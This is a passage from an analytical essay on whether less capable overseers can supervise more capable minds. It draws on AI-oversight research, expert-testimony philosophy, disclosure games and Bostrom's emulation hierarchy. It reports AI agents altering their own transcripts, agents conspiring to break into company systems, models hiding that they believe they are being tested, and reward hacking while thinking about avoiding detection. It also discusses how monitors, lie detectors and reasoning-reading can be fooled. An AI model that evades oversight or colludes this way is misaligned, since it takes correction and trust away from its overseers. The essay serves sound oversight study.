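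The calculation applies only to decisions that nobody could reverse, such as giving a citizen power over the office's own hardware. Most of a licensing office's mistakes could be reversed. If the office wrongly approved Ines but could suspend her and restore her earlier design, the mistake would do some harm but would not end oversight. The office can lengthen the half-life by making irreversible decisions more carefully and by making fewer of them.

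### What role-play can show

In all four games, Engels and colleagues instructed ordinary language models to act as opponents of oversight. This is a reasonable way to find out whether ability helps one side more than the other, and it let them include commercial models they could not have retrained.

But a model playing a part on request may differ from one with a hidden aim. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. They also note that Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what people like in an answer, and that the faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans. The official therefore can't use the games to estimate how likely he is to catch Ines if she has spent years planning to deceive him.

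The later study *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows that testing lie detectors on models told to lie can be misleading. It compared four detectors on such models and on 13 models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. On instructed lies, the detectors worked better with more capable models. On the trained models, three of the four dropped from a typical accuracy of 81–85% to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is guessing. The fourth, which read the model's written reasoning, was still right 82% of the time, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured that detector. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

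Some researchers use a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger, untrusted one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reports some success with weaker overseers on programming tasks.

### Measurements since the four games

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) returned to Mafia. They had a language model read transcripts of games and try to name the two hidden players in each. It got at least one right in 52% of games between AI players and 59% of games between people, compared with about 40% for guessing. Kao, Vats and Davis take the lower rate for AI games as evidence that the AI players deceived better. But with only 35 AI games and 28 human ones, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and the AI players also wrote far more.

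*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a gap more directly. It took models of four sizes from the same family, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and had each one judge AI agents of every size. The judge had to say whether an agent had honestly reported the results of a task. Ordinary judges were right 78–85% of the time about the smallest agents but only 62–71% of the time about the largest.

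The researchers then gave the judge a narrower job. In one example, an agent books a trip to Paris with a budget of $800, and the hotel stay must begin on the day the flight arrives. The judge only extracts facts, such as the total cost of $750, the arrival on 16 March and the check-in on 15 March. A program that checks logical formulas combines these facts and finds that the agent kept to the budget but got the date wrong. With this method, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96% for every size of agent, and even the smallest judge did well against the largest agent.

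In Engels and colleagues' terms, the new method made the task easy enough for the weakest judge to perform near the ceiling. It worked less well on two other sets of tasks, which tested safe behaviour and obedience to complicated instructions. Accuracy there was between 64% and 84%, even with a much stronger judge. Most of the remaining errors came from turning instructions into exact requirements and from reading the facts, which the official would also find hardest in Ines's case. The answers counted as correct were the majority verdicts of three leading models, not people.

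A judge's own ability may also matter more than the size of the gap. Kenton and colleagues found that when they replaced their weak judge with a weaker one, the model in training learned to fool it sooner, but this change both widened the gap and made the judge worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two effects using small models and mathematics problems. One judge was about six times the size of the model it judged, and a more capable judge was about five times the size of its own. If the gap were decisive, the first judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, its model needed about 26 training steps to reach a set level of success at fooling it, compared with 90 for the other. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, and Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with only 12 pairings.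 Still, the result gives the office a reason to ask how well the official checks designs, as well as how far Ines is ahead of him.

More able judges are not always better at checking, though. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were also better checkers. Solving ability made little difference on easy problems, and on the hardest ones it helped only above a certain level. This pattern resembles the floor, rising part and ceiling in Engels and colleagues' account. The official could therefore give up a great deal for an enhancement and be no better at checking the applications on his desk.

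An overseer can answer some questions almost regardless of the gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) looks for changes in behaviour between two versions of a model. It argues that the judge doesn't have to be more capable than either version, because its biases cancel out if they affect both equally. The official could put the same questions to Ines before and after her enhancement and look for differences in how she treats people. He would miss any change in his blind spots, and she could defeat the comparison by recognising the test and answering as she used to.

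### Errors that overseer and overseen share

An overseer can also fail by making the same mistake as the person under review, whichever of them is more able. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They had to allow for accuracy, because any two good models agree often simply by being right. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of answers by chance. The measure is

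κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If those two models agreed on 91% of answers, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

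Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Across 12 pairs of models, the stronger model gained more from training on the weaker one's labels on tasks where the two made different mistakes. Both findings are correlations from multiple-choice questions, so they don't prove that making a judge less like the model it oversees would improve its verdicts.

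*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on a larger scale. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Kim and colleagues also used each model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judges overrated weaker models, because they accepted mistakes they shared, and underrated stronger ones, because they marked a right answer wrong whenever they had got that question wrong. A trailing official who judged Ines by his own opinions would likewise approve the faults he shared with her and refuse good designs that went beyond his understanding, which would reduce both soundness and completeness.

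Adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ. If two officials each miss one dangerous design in ten, the chance that both miss a given dangerous design is one in 100 when their errors are independent, but one in ten when they have the same blind spots. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

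Choosing judges from different makers doesn't reliably prevent them from sharing errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two distinct models with the most similar errors came from different families. Retraining one judge from a new random starting point helps even less. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a second judge made this way added only about a tenth as much as an independent one would have. Copies of one official would presumably have even more in common, at least until their experiences diverged.

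People may start with an advantage because their errors are less alike than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual figure among human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. Emulations of different people might keep much of that variety, but giving everyone a standard enhancement could reduce it. If the state enhanced the official in the same way as Ines, they would share any blind spot the enhancement introduced. He could better follow her reasoning, but would perhaps be less likely to notice where it went wrong. An official without the enhancement, or with a different one, might still see the error.

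## Laypeople who judge experts

People already oversee others who know far more than they do. Jurors decide between forensic scientists who disagree, and members of parliament supervise agencies staffed by physicists and epidemiologists. Most of these overseers never become experts, so their methods may help an official who can't become Ines's equal.

### A novice and two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one expert over another when the two contradict each other. The novice lacks the time, money or ability to learn the subject, so he can't use his own opinions about it to decide who is right. Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes do better than the blind reliance on experts that the philosopher John Hardwig had described. A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight.

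Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement among other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests, and their track records. Suppose Ines says her redesigned memory is safe and Teo says it isn't. Both are far more capable than the official, and so is everyone else who understands the design. All of them would also benefit if the office approved enhancements more readily.

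The official will struggle to judge their arguments directly, because only experts can tell whether many of the premises are true. But he can watch how the dispute goes. If Teo rebuts every point Ines makes and she can't answer his, Teo is probably better informed. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone is a skilled debater or a well-coached witness. A wide gap between the official and the experts makes this worse, since Ines could probably make a bad answer sound good. The official also has to follow the dispute well enough to notice which points went unanswered. On the harder parts of Ines's design, he may be what Goldman calls an "ignoramus", a novice who can't even grasp the evidence.

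He could ask other enhanced citizens and go with the majority. How much each extra opinion is worth depends on how independent it is. Let H be the claim that the design is safe, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. Their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)].

Suppose the official starts at 50%, and each expert calls 80% of safe designs safe but also 20% of unsafe ones. The first favourable opinion multiplies the odds by four and raises his confidence to 80%. If the second expert judges independently and also says the design is safe, the odds rise fourfold again and his confidence reaches 94%. But if the second always repeats the first, the second opinion leaves the odds unchanged, and he should stay at 80%. He should also stay at 80% if the second sometimes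 disagrees with the first but is equally likely to agree whether the design is safe or unsafe. A hundred copies of Ines who reason as she does would therefore add almost no evidence to her own opinion.

Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group who follow a few leaders. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle behind it is not true in general. Even if Goldman is right, the official would need to know how each expert reached an opinion, and enhanced citizens could easily misreport this.

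Degrees, licences and other third-party appraisals have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. If every examiner is enhanced and wants looser rules, a certificate mostly shows that Teo or Ines has satisfied people with the same bias.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study in which 38% of research reports on new cancer drugs with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such evidence helps most when only one of the experts has something to gain. A bias that runs through a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect. Here, though, the official knows what the shared bias is, so he can give extra weight to anyone who speaks against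 it. Teo's warning could make the office stricter with him too, which is some reason to believe it, unless he has a private reason to want Ines refused.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person has special knowledge, even if the novice has none. Lucky guesses are unlikely when a question has thousands of possible answers, such as which medicine will cure a patient. Experts with proven track records can then vouch for others.

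This method works across any gap in ability, as long as the official can recognise the outcome. Ines could predict how a new memory design will score on 50 recall tests, and he could check the results without understanding the design. The method also works when the experts share an interest, because they can't influence the test results. But many of the outcomes he cares about take decades to appear. A patient deceiver could also answer accurately for years and lie only about the application that mattered. And a track record is evidence about the mind that produced it, so Ines's accuracy before she was enhanced is weaker evidence about her accuracy afterwards.

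### When rivals can prove what they say

The official could learn more if Ines and Teo had to support their claims with evidence that neither could fake. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) study people who try to influence a decision with verifiable information. They ask whether competition between them reveals everything the decision-maker needs.

Suppose every design has a risk score of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and the office imposes a year of supervision for each point. Ines knows her design's score. She can prove it or keep quiet, but she can't prove a false one. The official is naive, so if nobody proves the score, he assumes the average, 2.5. The table shows how many years of supervision he imposes.

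| True score | Ines alone, who wants less supervision | Ines and a rival who wants her to have more | Ines and an ally who also wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

Ines proves the score when it is 1 or 2, because silence would bring her extra supervision, and hides it when it is 3 or 4. If Teo is her rival and has the same evidence, he proves the scores she would hide. The official then gets the right answer every time, even though he doesn't understand the design or the motives of Ines and Teo. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), this result requires that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

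A shrewder official could manage without Teo. He would reason that Ines would have proved a 1 or a 2, so her silence must mean a 3 or a 4, and he would assume 3.5. But if he assumed 3.5, she would do better to prove a 3, so silence can only mean a 4. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' preferences. The official would also have to be sure that Ines could prove her score. If some honest applicants can't prove theirs, he will give them four years of supervision whatever their designs are like.

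According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition alone isn't generally enough for a naive decision-maker; the parties' interests must also be sufficiently opposed. The last column of the table shows what happens when they aren't. If Teo plans to apply for the same enhancement, he may want short supervision to become normal, and both parties will then hide the same information.

Even fierce rivals may reveal nothing if each can provide evidence only about itself. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy the better one only if it has more than a 50% chance of working. Each company can reveal which customers its own drug suits or reveal nothing.

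| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% each | Company 1: 40%, Company 2: 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | Company 1: 20%, Company 2: 40% | 34% each |

The percentages are shares of all customers. Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. Yet both companies would sell more if both revealed. The result changes if each can also publish evidence about the other's drug, because each then gains by doing so. A licensing office should therefore let Teo test Ines's design and publish what he finds, instead of only inviting him to submit his own design.

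Adding informants has limits too. Kartik, Lee and Suen find in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019) that a decision-maker can be worse off with more informants when proving something is costly. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention that when parties speak in turn, each may keep quiet for fear of what the others would reveal in reply. Ines and Teo could easily do the same if they knew each other's secrets.

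If nothing can be proved, opposed interests don't help. Ines will say 1 and Teo will say 4 whatever the truth is, and the official is left with his guess of 2.5.

### Waiting for complaints

An office also has to know what citizens do after it licenses them. Legislatures have a similar problem with government agencies, whose staff usually know more about their work than legislators do. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compare two ways of handling it, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge agencies in court, then waits for complaints.

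As Magazinnik explains their argument in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, legislators prefer alarms because other people do the watching and the complaints concern things voters care about. A Congress that rarely patrols may therefore still be overseeing its agencies. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann 1996) likewise describes an overseer who knows less than the regulator but takes cues from the media, interest groups and constituents. Congress can then act on what it learns, and Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that its oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave. But in *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) identify some conditions under which handing power to experts improves government and others under which it amounts to giving up control.

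Fire alarms save the overseer work by leaving it to those who complain, who must notice the harm, work out who caused it and find evidence that the overseer can check. People can do all this when a neighbour dumps waste in a river, but they might never notice that Ines has gradually shifted their opinions over several years. Perhaps only another enhanced citizen could tell. Fire alarms also depend on the harm leaving somebody able to complain.

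Complainants also need the right motives. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021), Cameron and Gordon point out that students complain about unexpectedly low grades but not unexpectedly high ones. Ines would appeal if the office wrongly refused her, but she wouldn't report that it had wrongly approved her. An overseer also learns to ignore someone who complains about everything. Cameron and Gordon describe this problem in American appeal courts, where a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling but loses influence by dissenting too often.

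Cameron and Gordon use a model of elections to compare two kinds of complainant. A challenger wants the politician's job and will report any failure, whatever the policy. An interest group cares only about getting its favourite policy. If voters can't check the complaints, neither complainant is useful, because each would say the same thing whatever had happened. If voters can check, and the politician can also publish proof of successes, a challenger brings out all the available evidence. An interest group may not, because it will keep quiet about the failures of a policy it likes. A weak politician can therefore avoid bad publicity by adopting that policy. Similarly, a company that sold memory designs might expose faults in every design but its own, and Ines could avoid its scrutiny by becoming a customer.

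Their model also shows how alarms can make behaviour worse. Suppose a politician thinks policy A has a 60% chance of being right and policy B only 40%. If A fails, a challenger will find proof half the time, but if B fails, only a quarter of the time. A therefore has a 20% chance of public failure (0.4 × 0.5) and B a 15% chance (0.6 × 0.25). If voters hear only about failures, the politician is safer choosing B, even though it is more likely to be wrong. Likewise, if an office relied on complaints alone, Ines might choose a design whose faults were hard to prove over one with fewer faults. Letting her prove her successes would reduce this incentive, at least when the people watching her were true rivals.

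The official could still patrol by inspecting a few citizens at random, which would catch some harms that nobody else had noticed or wanted to report.

### Whether these methods survive a large gap

The human record may be a poor guide to Ines, because human experts and laypeople are fairly similar. Many jurors could have become forensic scientists with enough years of study. An engineer who certifies a bridge may have to drive across it, needs a salary, will grow old, and can go to prison. Agencies obey legislatures partly for such reasons. Ines might keep backups in several places, live through centuries between inspections, and be unaffected by a mistake that ruined ordinary people's lives. The gap between her and the official might be more like the gap between a human and a chimpanzee than the one between an expert and a juror, and Bostrom remarks that chimpanzees do not rule humans.

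Defenders of weaker overseers can reply that these methods work through rivalry and evidence, and don't require a small gap in ability. The table of risk scores stays the same if Ines and Teo become a thousand times more able. The official still learns the score if one of them wants it known and can prove it. He can also see a failed prediction just as easily, however clever the person who made it.

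That reply is sound for claims the official can check, such as a proof that a kernel accepts or the result of a recall test. But a large gap can undermine the conditions the methods need. Ines may easily forge evidence that an ordinary applicant can't. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can hide other people's information among useless messages, as if the decision-maker could read everything without effort. Ines could bury Teo's one important page under a million accurate ones. The office could limit how much each side submits, as Kenton and colleagues limited their critic.

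Rivalry may also fail on the questions that matter most. Ines and Teo might compete over a single licence but agree that enhanced citizens should run the licensing office. If every enhanced citizen wanted that, no rival would have a reason to reveal why this was dangerous, and the unenhanced might not be able to find out. Human experts sometimes unite against the public too, but they usually have colleagues, relatives or former students outside the profession who share the public's interests. To have the same protection, the office would need some people of Ines's ability who stood to lose if she deceived it.

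The reply also leaves the point about force unanswered. An overseer can learn from rivals and complaints what is wrong, but somebody still has to be able to stop it. A legislature can cut an agency's budget, and courts can jail its director. If Ines could move to hardware beyond the office's reach, the official would have no way to suspend her, even if Teo proved that her design was dangerous.

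## Supervisors weaker than those they supervise

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes an institution in which the weaker party can always coerce the stronger. Its members are emulations, and a few humans control the hardware they run on, so no emulation can move out of reach. Bostrom was thinking of a single project that uses emulations to build a superintelligence. Such a project would have far more power over its emulations than a state normally has over its citizens. But a state could borrow parts of the design, and the official might then be able to oversee Ines without becoming her equal.

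Bostrom observes that a group can behave in ways that none of its members want. For example, a totalitarian state might survive even if everybody hated it, because nobody could organise a revolt. He asks whether a better institution could use the same effect to keep a system's aims sound as the minds inside it grew more capable.

### A panel of unenhanced peers

The first stage begins with emulations whose motives are already good, but an enhancement might corrupt those motives. Human minds cope well with ageing and minor injury because our ancestors faced them too, but evolution did not prepare our characters to withstand a redesigned memory. The project therefore tests each enhancement on a small group first, and a panel of peers without it studies the results. If the panel is satisfied, everyone else can have the enhancement. If it finds corruption, the group gets no further enhancements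 and takes no part in important decisions, at least until the others have advanced enough to readmit its members safely. Bostrom adds in a note that the project could also pause the corrupted emulations, return them to an earlier state or kill them.

Suppose 20 emulations out of 1,000 receive Ines's new memory. Even if all 20 are treacherous, they make up 2% of the population and are only a little more able than the rest, so they would struggle to take over. The panel can then repeat the process with the next enhancement. No panel has to judge minds much more able than its own members, although the last generation may be far more able than the first.

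The weak point is the panel's tests of character. Members can check a test on people they know well, but none of those people has the enhancement, so the panel has to rely on the test for minds outside the range it was tried on. Questions that catch every ordinary liar might not catch one who remembers everything she has said. Smaller steps and longer trials reduce this risk but slow the project.

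Bostrom also worries about flaws too slight for any single trial to reveal. Suppose each enhancement makes people 1% less concerned about others, and the panel can't detect a change smaller than 5%. If it compares each generation only with the one before, it will approve every step, and after 50 steps people will have lost about 40% of their concern. A panel that compared each generation with the original one would notice the loss by the sixth step.

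He therefore suggests that unmodified originals keep reviewing people through many later enhancements, with the power to send them back. These reviewers are better placed to notice slow drift, but they fall further behind in ability with each enhancement. They would also change with experience. Forethought argues that digital error correction could keep stored data intact for millions of years or more. The project could store the originals and start them afresh for each review, but they would then keep nothing they learned in earlier reviews.

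### The least able at the top

An emulation with a hidden aim could behave well until her trial was over. Bostrom's second stage is therefore a permanent hierarchy in which each level watches a somewhat abler one. Humans are the least able but hold the most power. He calls this an "inverse meritocracy" and compares the human in charge to a demented king with an incompetent court, which oversees a mediocre administration, which governs a capable people.

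Suppose a majority of the most capable emulations were corrupt, and the humans ordered them all back to an earlier state. In any past society, the weaker supervisors would probably have lost such a conflict. Bostrom thinks the outcome is less clear in a society of software, because its designers can give supervisors powers that no ruler has ever had.

| Power | How it helps a less able supervisor |
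|---|---|
| Full records of what subordinates say and do | He can study a subtle act afterwards, as slowly as he needs to |
| One-way observation | Subordinates hear from him only what he chooses to send, so they can't easily study or persuade him |
| Reward and punishment | He can influence acts that he doesn't see |
| Pausing | He can stop an act while he works out what it is |
| Deletion | He can remove a dangerous mind for good |
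| Reversion to an earlier state | He can undo a change without knowing what went wrong |
| Simulated tests | He can see what subordinates do when they think nobody is watching |
| Access to inner monologue | He can learn of a plan before anyone acts on it |
| Control of emotions | He can calm a subordinate who is about to rebel |

Every supervisor except those at the top has his own supervisor, who uses the same powers to watch him. Together, these powers leave subordinates few chances to use their greater ability against a supervisor, even though none of the powers makes him any cleverer.

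Reversion may be the most useful. If the new memory makes Ines callous, the official can restore the state he saved before adding it, without understanding how callousness works. Editing the fault out could be less reliable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested for making language models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. Reversion avoids that problem if the official saved her state before the fault appeared, but Ines loses everything she has learned and done since then.

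Simulated tests can deter conspiracies. Suppose supervisors stage nine out of every ten invitations to join one. Anyone who accepts an invitation has a 90% chance of giving herself away, and most people will report a real conspirator. This works on minds of any ability, as long as they can't tell a staged invitation from a real one. But the less able party has to build the simulation, and the more able one may see through it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, researchers found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Good behaviour in those cases is weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

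Records can also be unreliable. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators of a break-in by AI agents found the agents had altered small parts of some of their own transcripts.

### Conspiracies without messages

Supervisors can record everything their subordinates say to one another, but Bostrom suspects that very able minds could coordinate with little or no communication. Each might work out how the others would respond to some event. Suppose 100 copies of Ines, all isolated from one another, notice that a fault has stopped the recordings. Each knows that the other 99 have probably noticed it too and are also considering whether to act. If one copy concludes that it should act now, the rest may well conclude the same, without sending any message that the supervisors could intercept.

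Bostrom raises this worry about superintelligent artificial agents, but copies of one person might need less intelligence to coordinate silently, because each could predict the others by asking what she would do herself. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents conspired for several days in summer 2026 to break into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident makes it harder to dismiss the idea that agents could combine against the people who run them, though it doesn't show that they could do so silently.

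Emulations may be easier to supervise than artificial agents in some respects. They feel fear, pride and remorse, grow attached to friends and family, and may reveal their intentions through body language. An artificial agent might have none of these traits, and a small change to its design could suddenly make it much more capable. However, its designers might give it simple motives that they could state exactly. Ines starts with the human traits, but she could lose more of them with each redesign.

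Experience with human institutions doesn't settle the question. Bostrom notes that social scientists can't reliably predict when a revolution will break out or how it will end, even with plenty of history to study. He thinks the designers of a digital institution might do better, because they can copy its members and start with members who have no power. But he warns that an elaborate system of checks adds new ways to fail, and that the people at its head may be corrupted by their position.

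### Reading a mind instead of matching it

Access to thoughts comes closer than any of the supervisor's other powers to substituting for ability. Even a more intelligent official might not know what Ines was thinking when she wrote her design. But an official who could read her thoughts could find out whether she had deliberately hidden a flaw, because a thought like "He'll never look in the appendix" takes no great intelligence to understand.

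AI developers already monitor models in this way, most simply by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of AI models, Lindsey (2026) warns that this method may become less useful as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

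A supervisor who listened to Ines's inner monologue would still miss whatever influenced her without entering it. Nobody can explain step by step how they recognise a friend's face, for example. Language models are similar. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the models can report and deliberately reason with only a small part of what they represent internally, while much more processing happens automatically.

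Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which are meant to put a language model's internal state into words. At any moment, that state is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model describes the list in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, this method showed that it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

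A weak overseer can easily check how closely the two lists match, but a close match doesn't make the description true, because the words may work as a code that only the second copy can use. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training normally begins with Claude's guesses about what the model might be thinking, but the researchers replaced these with entirely implausible ones. The resulting tool rebuilt the numbers nearly as well as one that began with plausible guesses, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Tools that begin with plausible guesses can also give incorrect explanations, as Neuronpedia (2026), a site where people can try them, warns its users.

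The describer also starts out as a copy of the model whose thoughts it describes, which raises the same problem as Kim and Lee's translator. In Ines's case, the describer would be another person, who would probably share her loyalties.

Simpler tools avoid this difficulty. A probe is a small program that looks for one pattern in a model's internal numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models that cheat to earn a reward show a clear internal signal, which probes can detect during the cheating. Goodfire sells tools for studying AI models, so it has an interest in the result. Still, a probe has almost none of the model's general ability, so this is some of the best evidence that a weak monitor can catch misconduct by a strong mind. But people have to train probes on labelled examples, so probes can find only the kinds of misconduct that people already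 know how to label.

A reviewer can also compare a mind with an earlier version of itself. Shone and Dunlap compared each artificial neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that the modification had introduced. Bostrom's panel could do something similar with the parts of Ines's mind that she left alone, but a completely new kind of memory would have no earlier version to compare it with.

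Lindsey says that Anthropic's team, which used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Some of Anthropic's monitors already rely on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise states that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The official could use tools like these to decide which parts of Ines's application to examine more closely, but he would be unwise to approve it just because they had found nothing.

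Even perfect mind reading would solve only part of his original problem. If Ines's design has a fault that she hasn't noticed, he won't find it in her thoughts. If the enhancement changes her values and she sincerely prefers the new ones, she may have nothing to hide. And he might read every step of her reasoning about memory without understanding it. Mind reading helps most with deliberate deception, so he would still need other ways to check the design.

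### What the supervisors would cost

Bostrom imagines a digital police force with one officer for every two workers, one special officer for every two officers, and so on. For a workforce of *N*, the layers contain *N*/2, *N*/4, *N*/8 and so on. These add up to at most *N*, however many layers there are, so supervision at most doubles the number of minds the system has to run. In general, if each supervisor watches *m* subordinates, the system needs at most *N*/(*m* − 1) supervisors. The table shows the figures for 4,096 workers.

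| Subordinates per supervisor | Layers, up to a single supervisor | Total supervisors | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4,095 | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 33% |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 14% |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 7% |

These figures assume that every mind uses the same amount of computing power, but less able minds may need less. If each layer used 20% less per mind than the layer it watched, the limit for pairs would fall from 100% to 67%. Hierarchies that use less computing power overall also have fewer layers, so each supervisor has to bridge a larger gap in ability, but adding layers creates more chances for error.

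The limit covers the number of supervisors, not how much they understand. Suppose a supervisor needs three hours to follow one hour of a more capable subordinate's work. With two subordinates, he can follow only a sixth of what they do. He could run faster or take on fewer subordinates, but either would raise the cost.

Bostrom leaves open whether supervisors must also watch their subordinates' subordinates, to check that the level in between is doing its job. This could be expensive. If 1,000 workers have 500 supervisors, and the next layer has to watch both groups as closely, it needs 750 members. The layer above that needs 625. The layers never shrink towards a single supervisor, so the total cost has no limit. Spot checks would be far cheaper. If each layer gave the level two below it only a tenth of that attention, supervision would add less than about 122% to the cost of the workers.

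A project that uses as much computing power for supervision as for work can run only half as many workers on the same hardware. It also needs time to build and test the supervisors' tools, though it could do this while developing the emulations. Bostrom thinks a project without strong immediate competition could accept both drawbacks. In a close race, a project might have to give up supervision unless its rivals faced the same drawbacks.

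### Volunteers and the right to leave

Bostrom himself says that the institution he describes sounds like a North Korean labour camp. If emulations are people, running it could be a serious crime against them. He proposes using only volunteers, who could withdraw at any time. The project would store those who withdrew and commit to restarting them in much better conditions once the dangerous period was over. Those who stayed would live in comfort, with plenty of time for sleep and recreation.

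The right to withdraw is fairly safe for the project because anyone who withdraws goes into storage instead of out into the world. Storage also makes withdrawal a poor way out. Someone who leaves an ordinary job keeps her friends and the rest of her life, but Ines would lose contact with everyone she knew until a date other people chose, and she might put up with a great deal to avoid that.

She would also have to trust the people who made the promise, because they would decide when the danger had passed and might find reasons to keep waiting. Bostrom's project at least has a foreseeable end. A society that kept licensing new enhancements might never agree that the danger was over, so a promise to restart her would need a fixed date or an independent judge.

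Bostrom adds that the project must make the offer in good faith. It must not, for example, give emulations a fear of being halted or prevent them from thinking clearly about their choices. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a supervisor's power over their emotions. A supervisor who can calm a subordinate about to rebel can also calm one about to resign, so her contentment is not evidence that she wants to stay. The project would probably have to give up that power. It would also need to let her resign to someone other than her supervisor, because he has a reason to ignore her.

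Protecting the emulations can make the project less safe. Bostrom points out that ethical limits on experiments could delay research into testing and adjusting their motives. If enhancement continued in the meantime, emulations might become dangerously capable before anyone knew how to check their aims. Less scrupulous teams might also take the lead.

The promises can also conflict with the panel's work. Suppose the panel decides that the new memory has corrupted Ines and wants to return her to her earlier state, but she withdraws first. The project is then committed to restarting a mind that its panel considers dangerous. It could require volunteers to agree to reversion before they are enhanced, but the enhanced Ines might have good reasons for refusing that the earlier Ines could not have foreseen.

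## Governing enhanced digital persons without leading overseers

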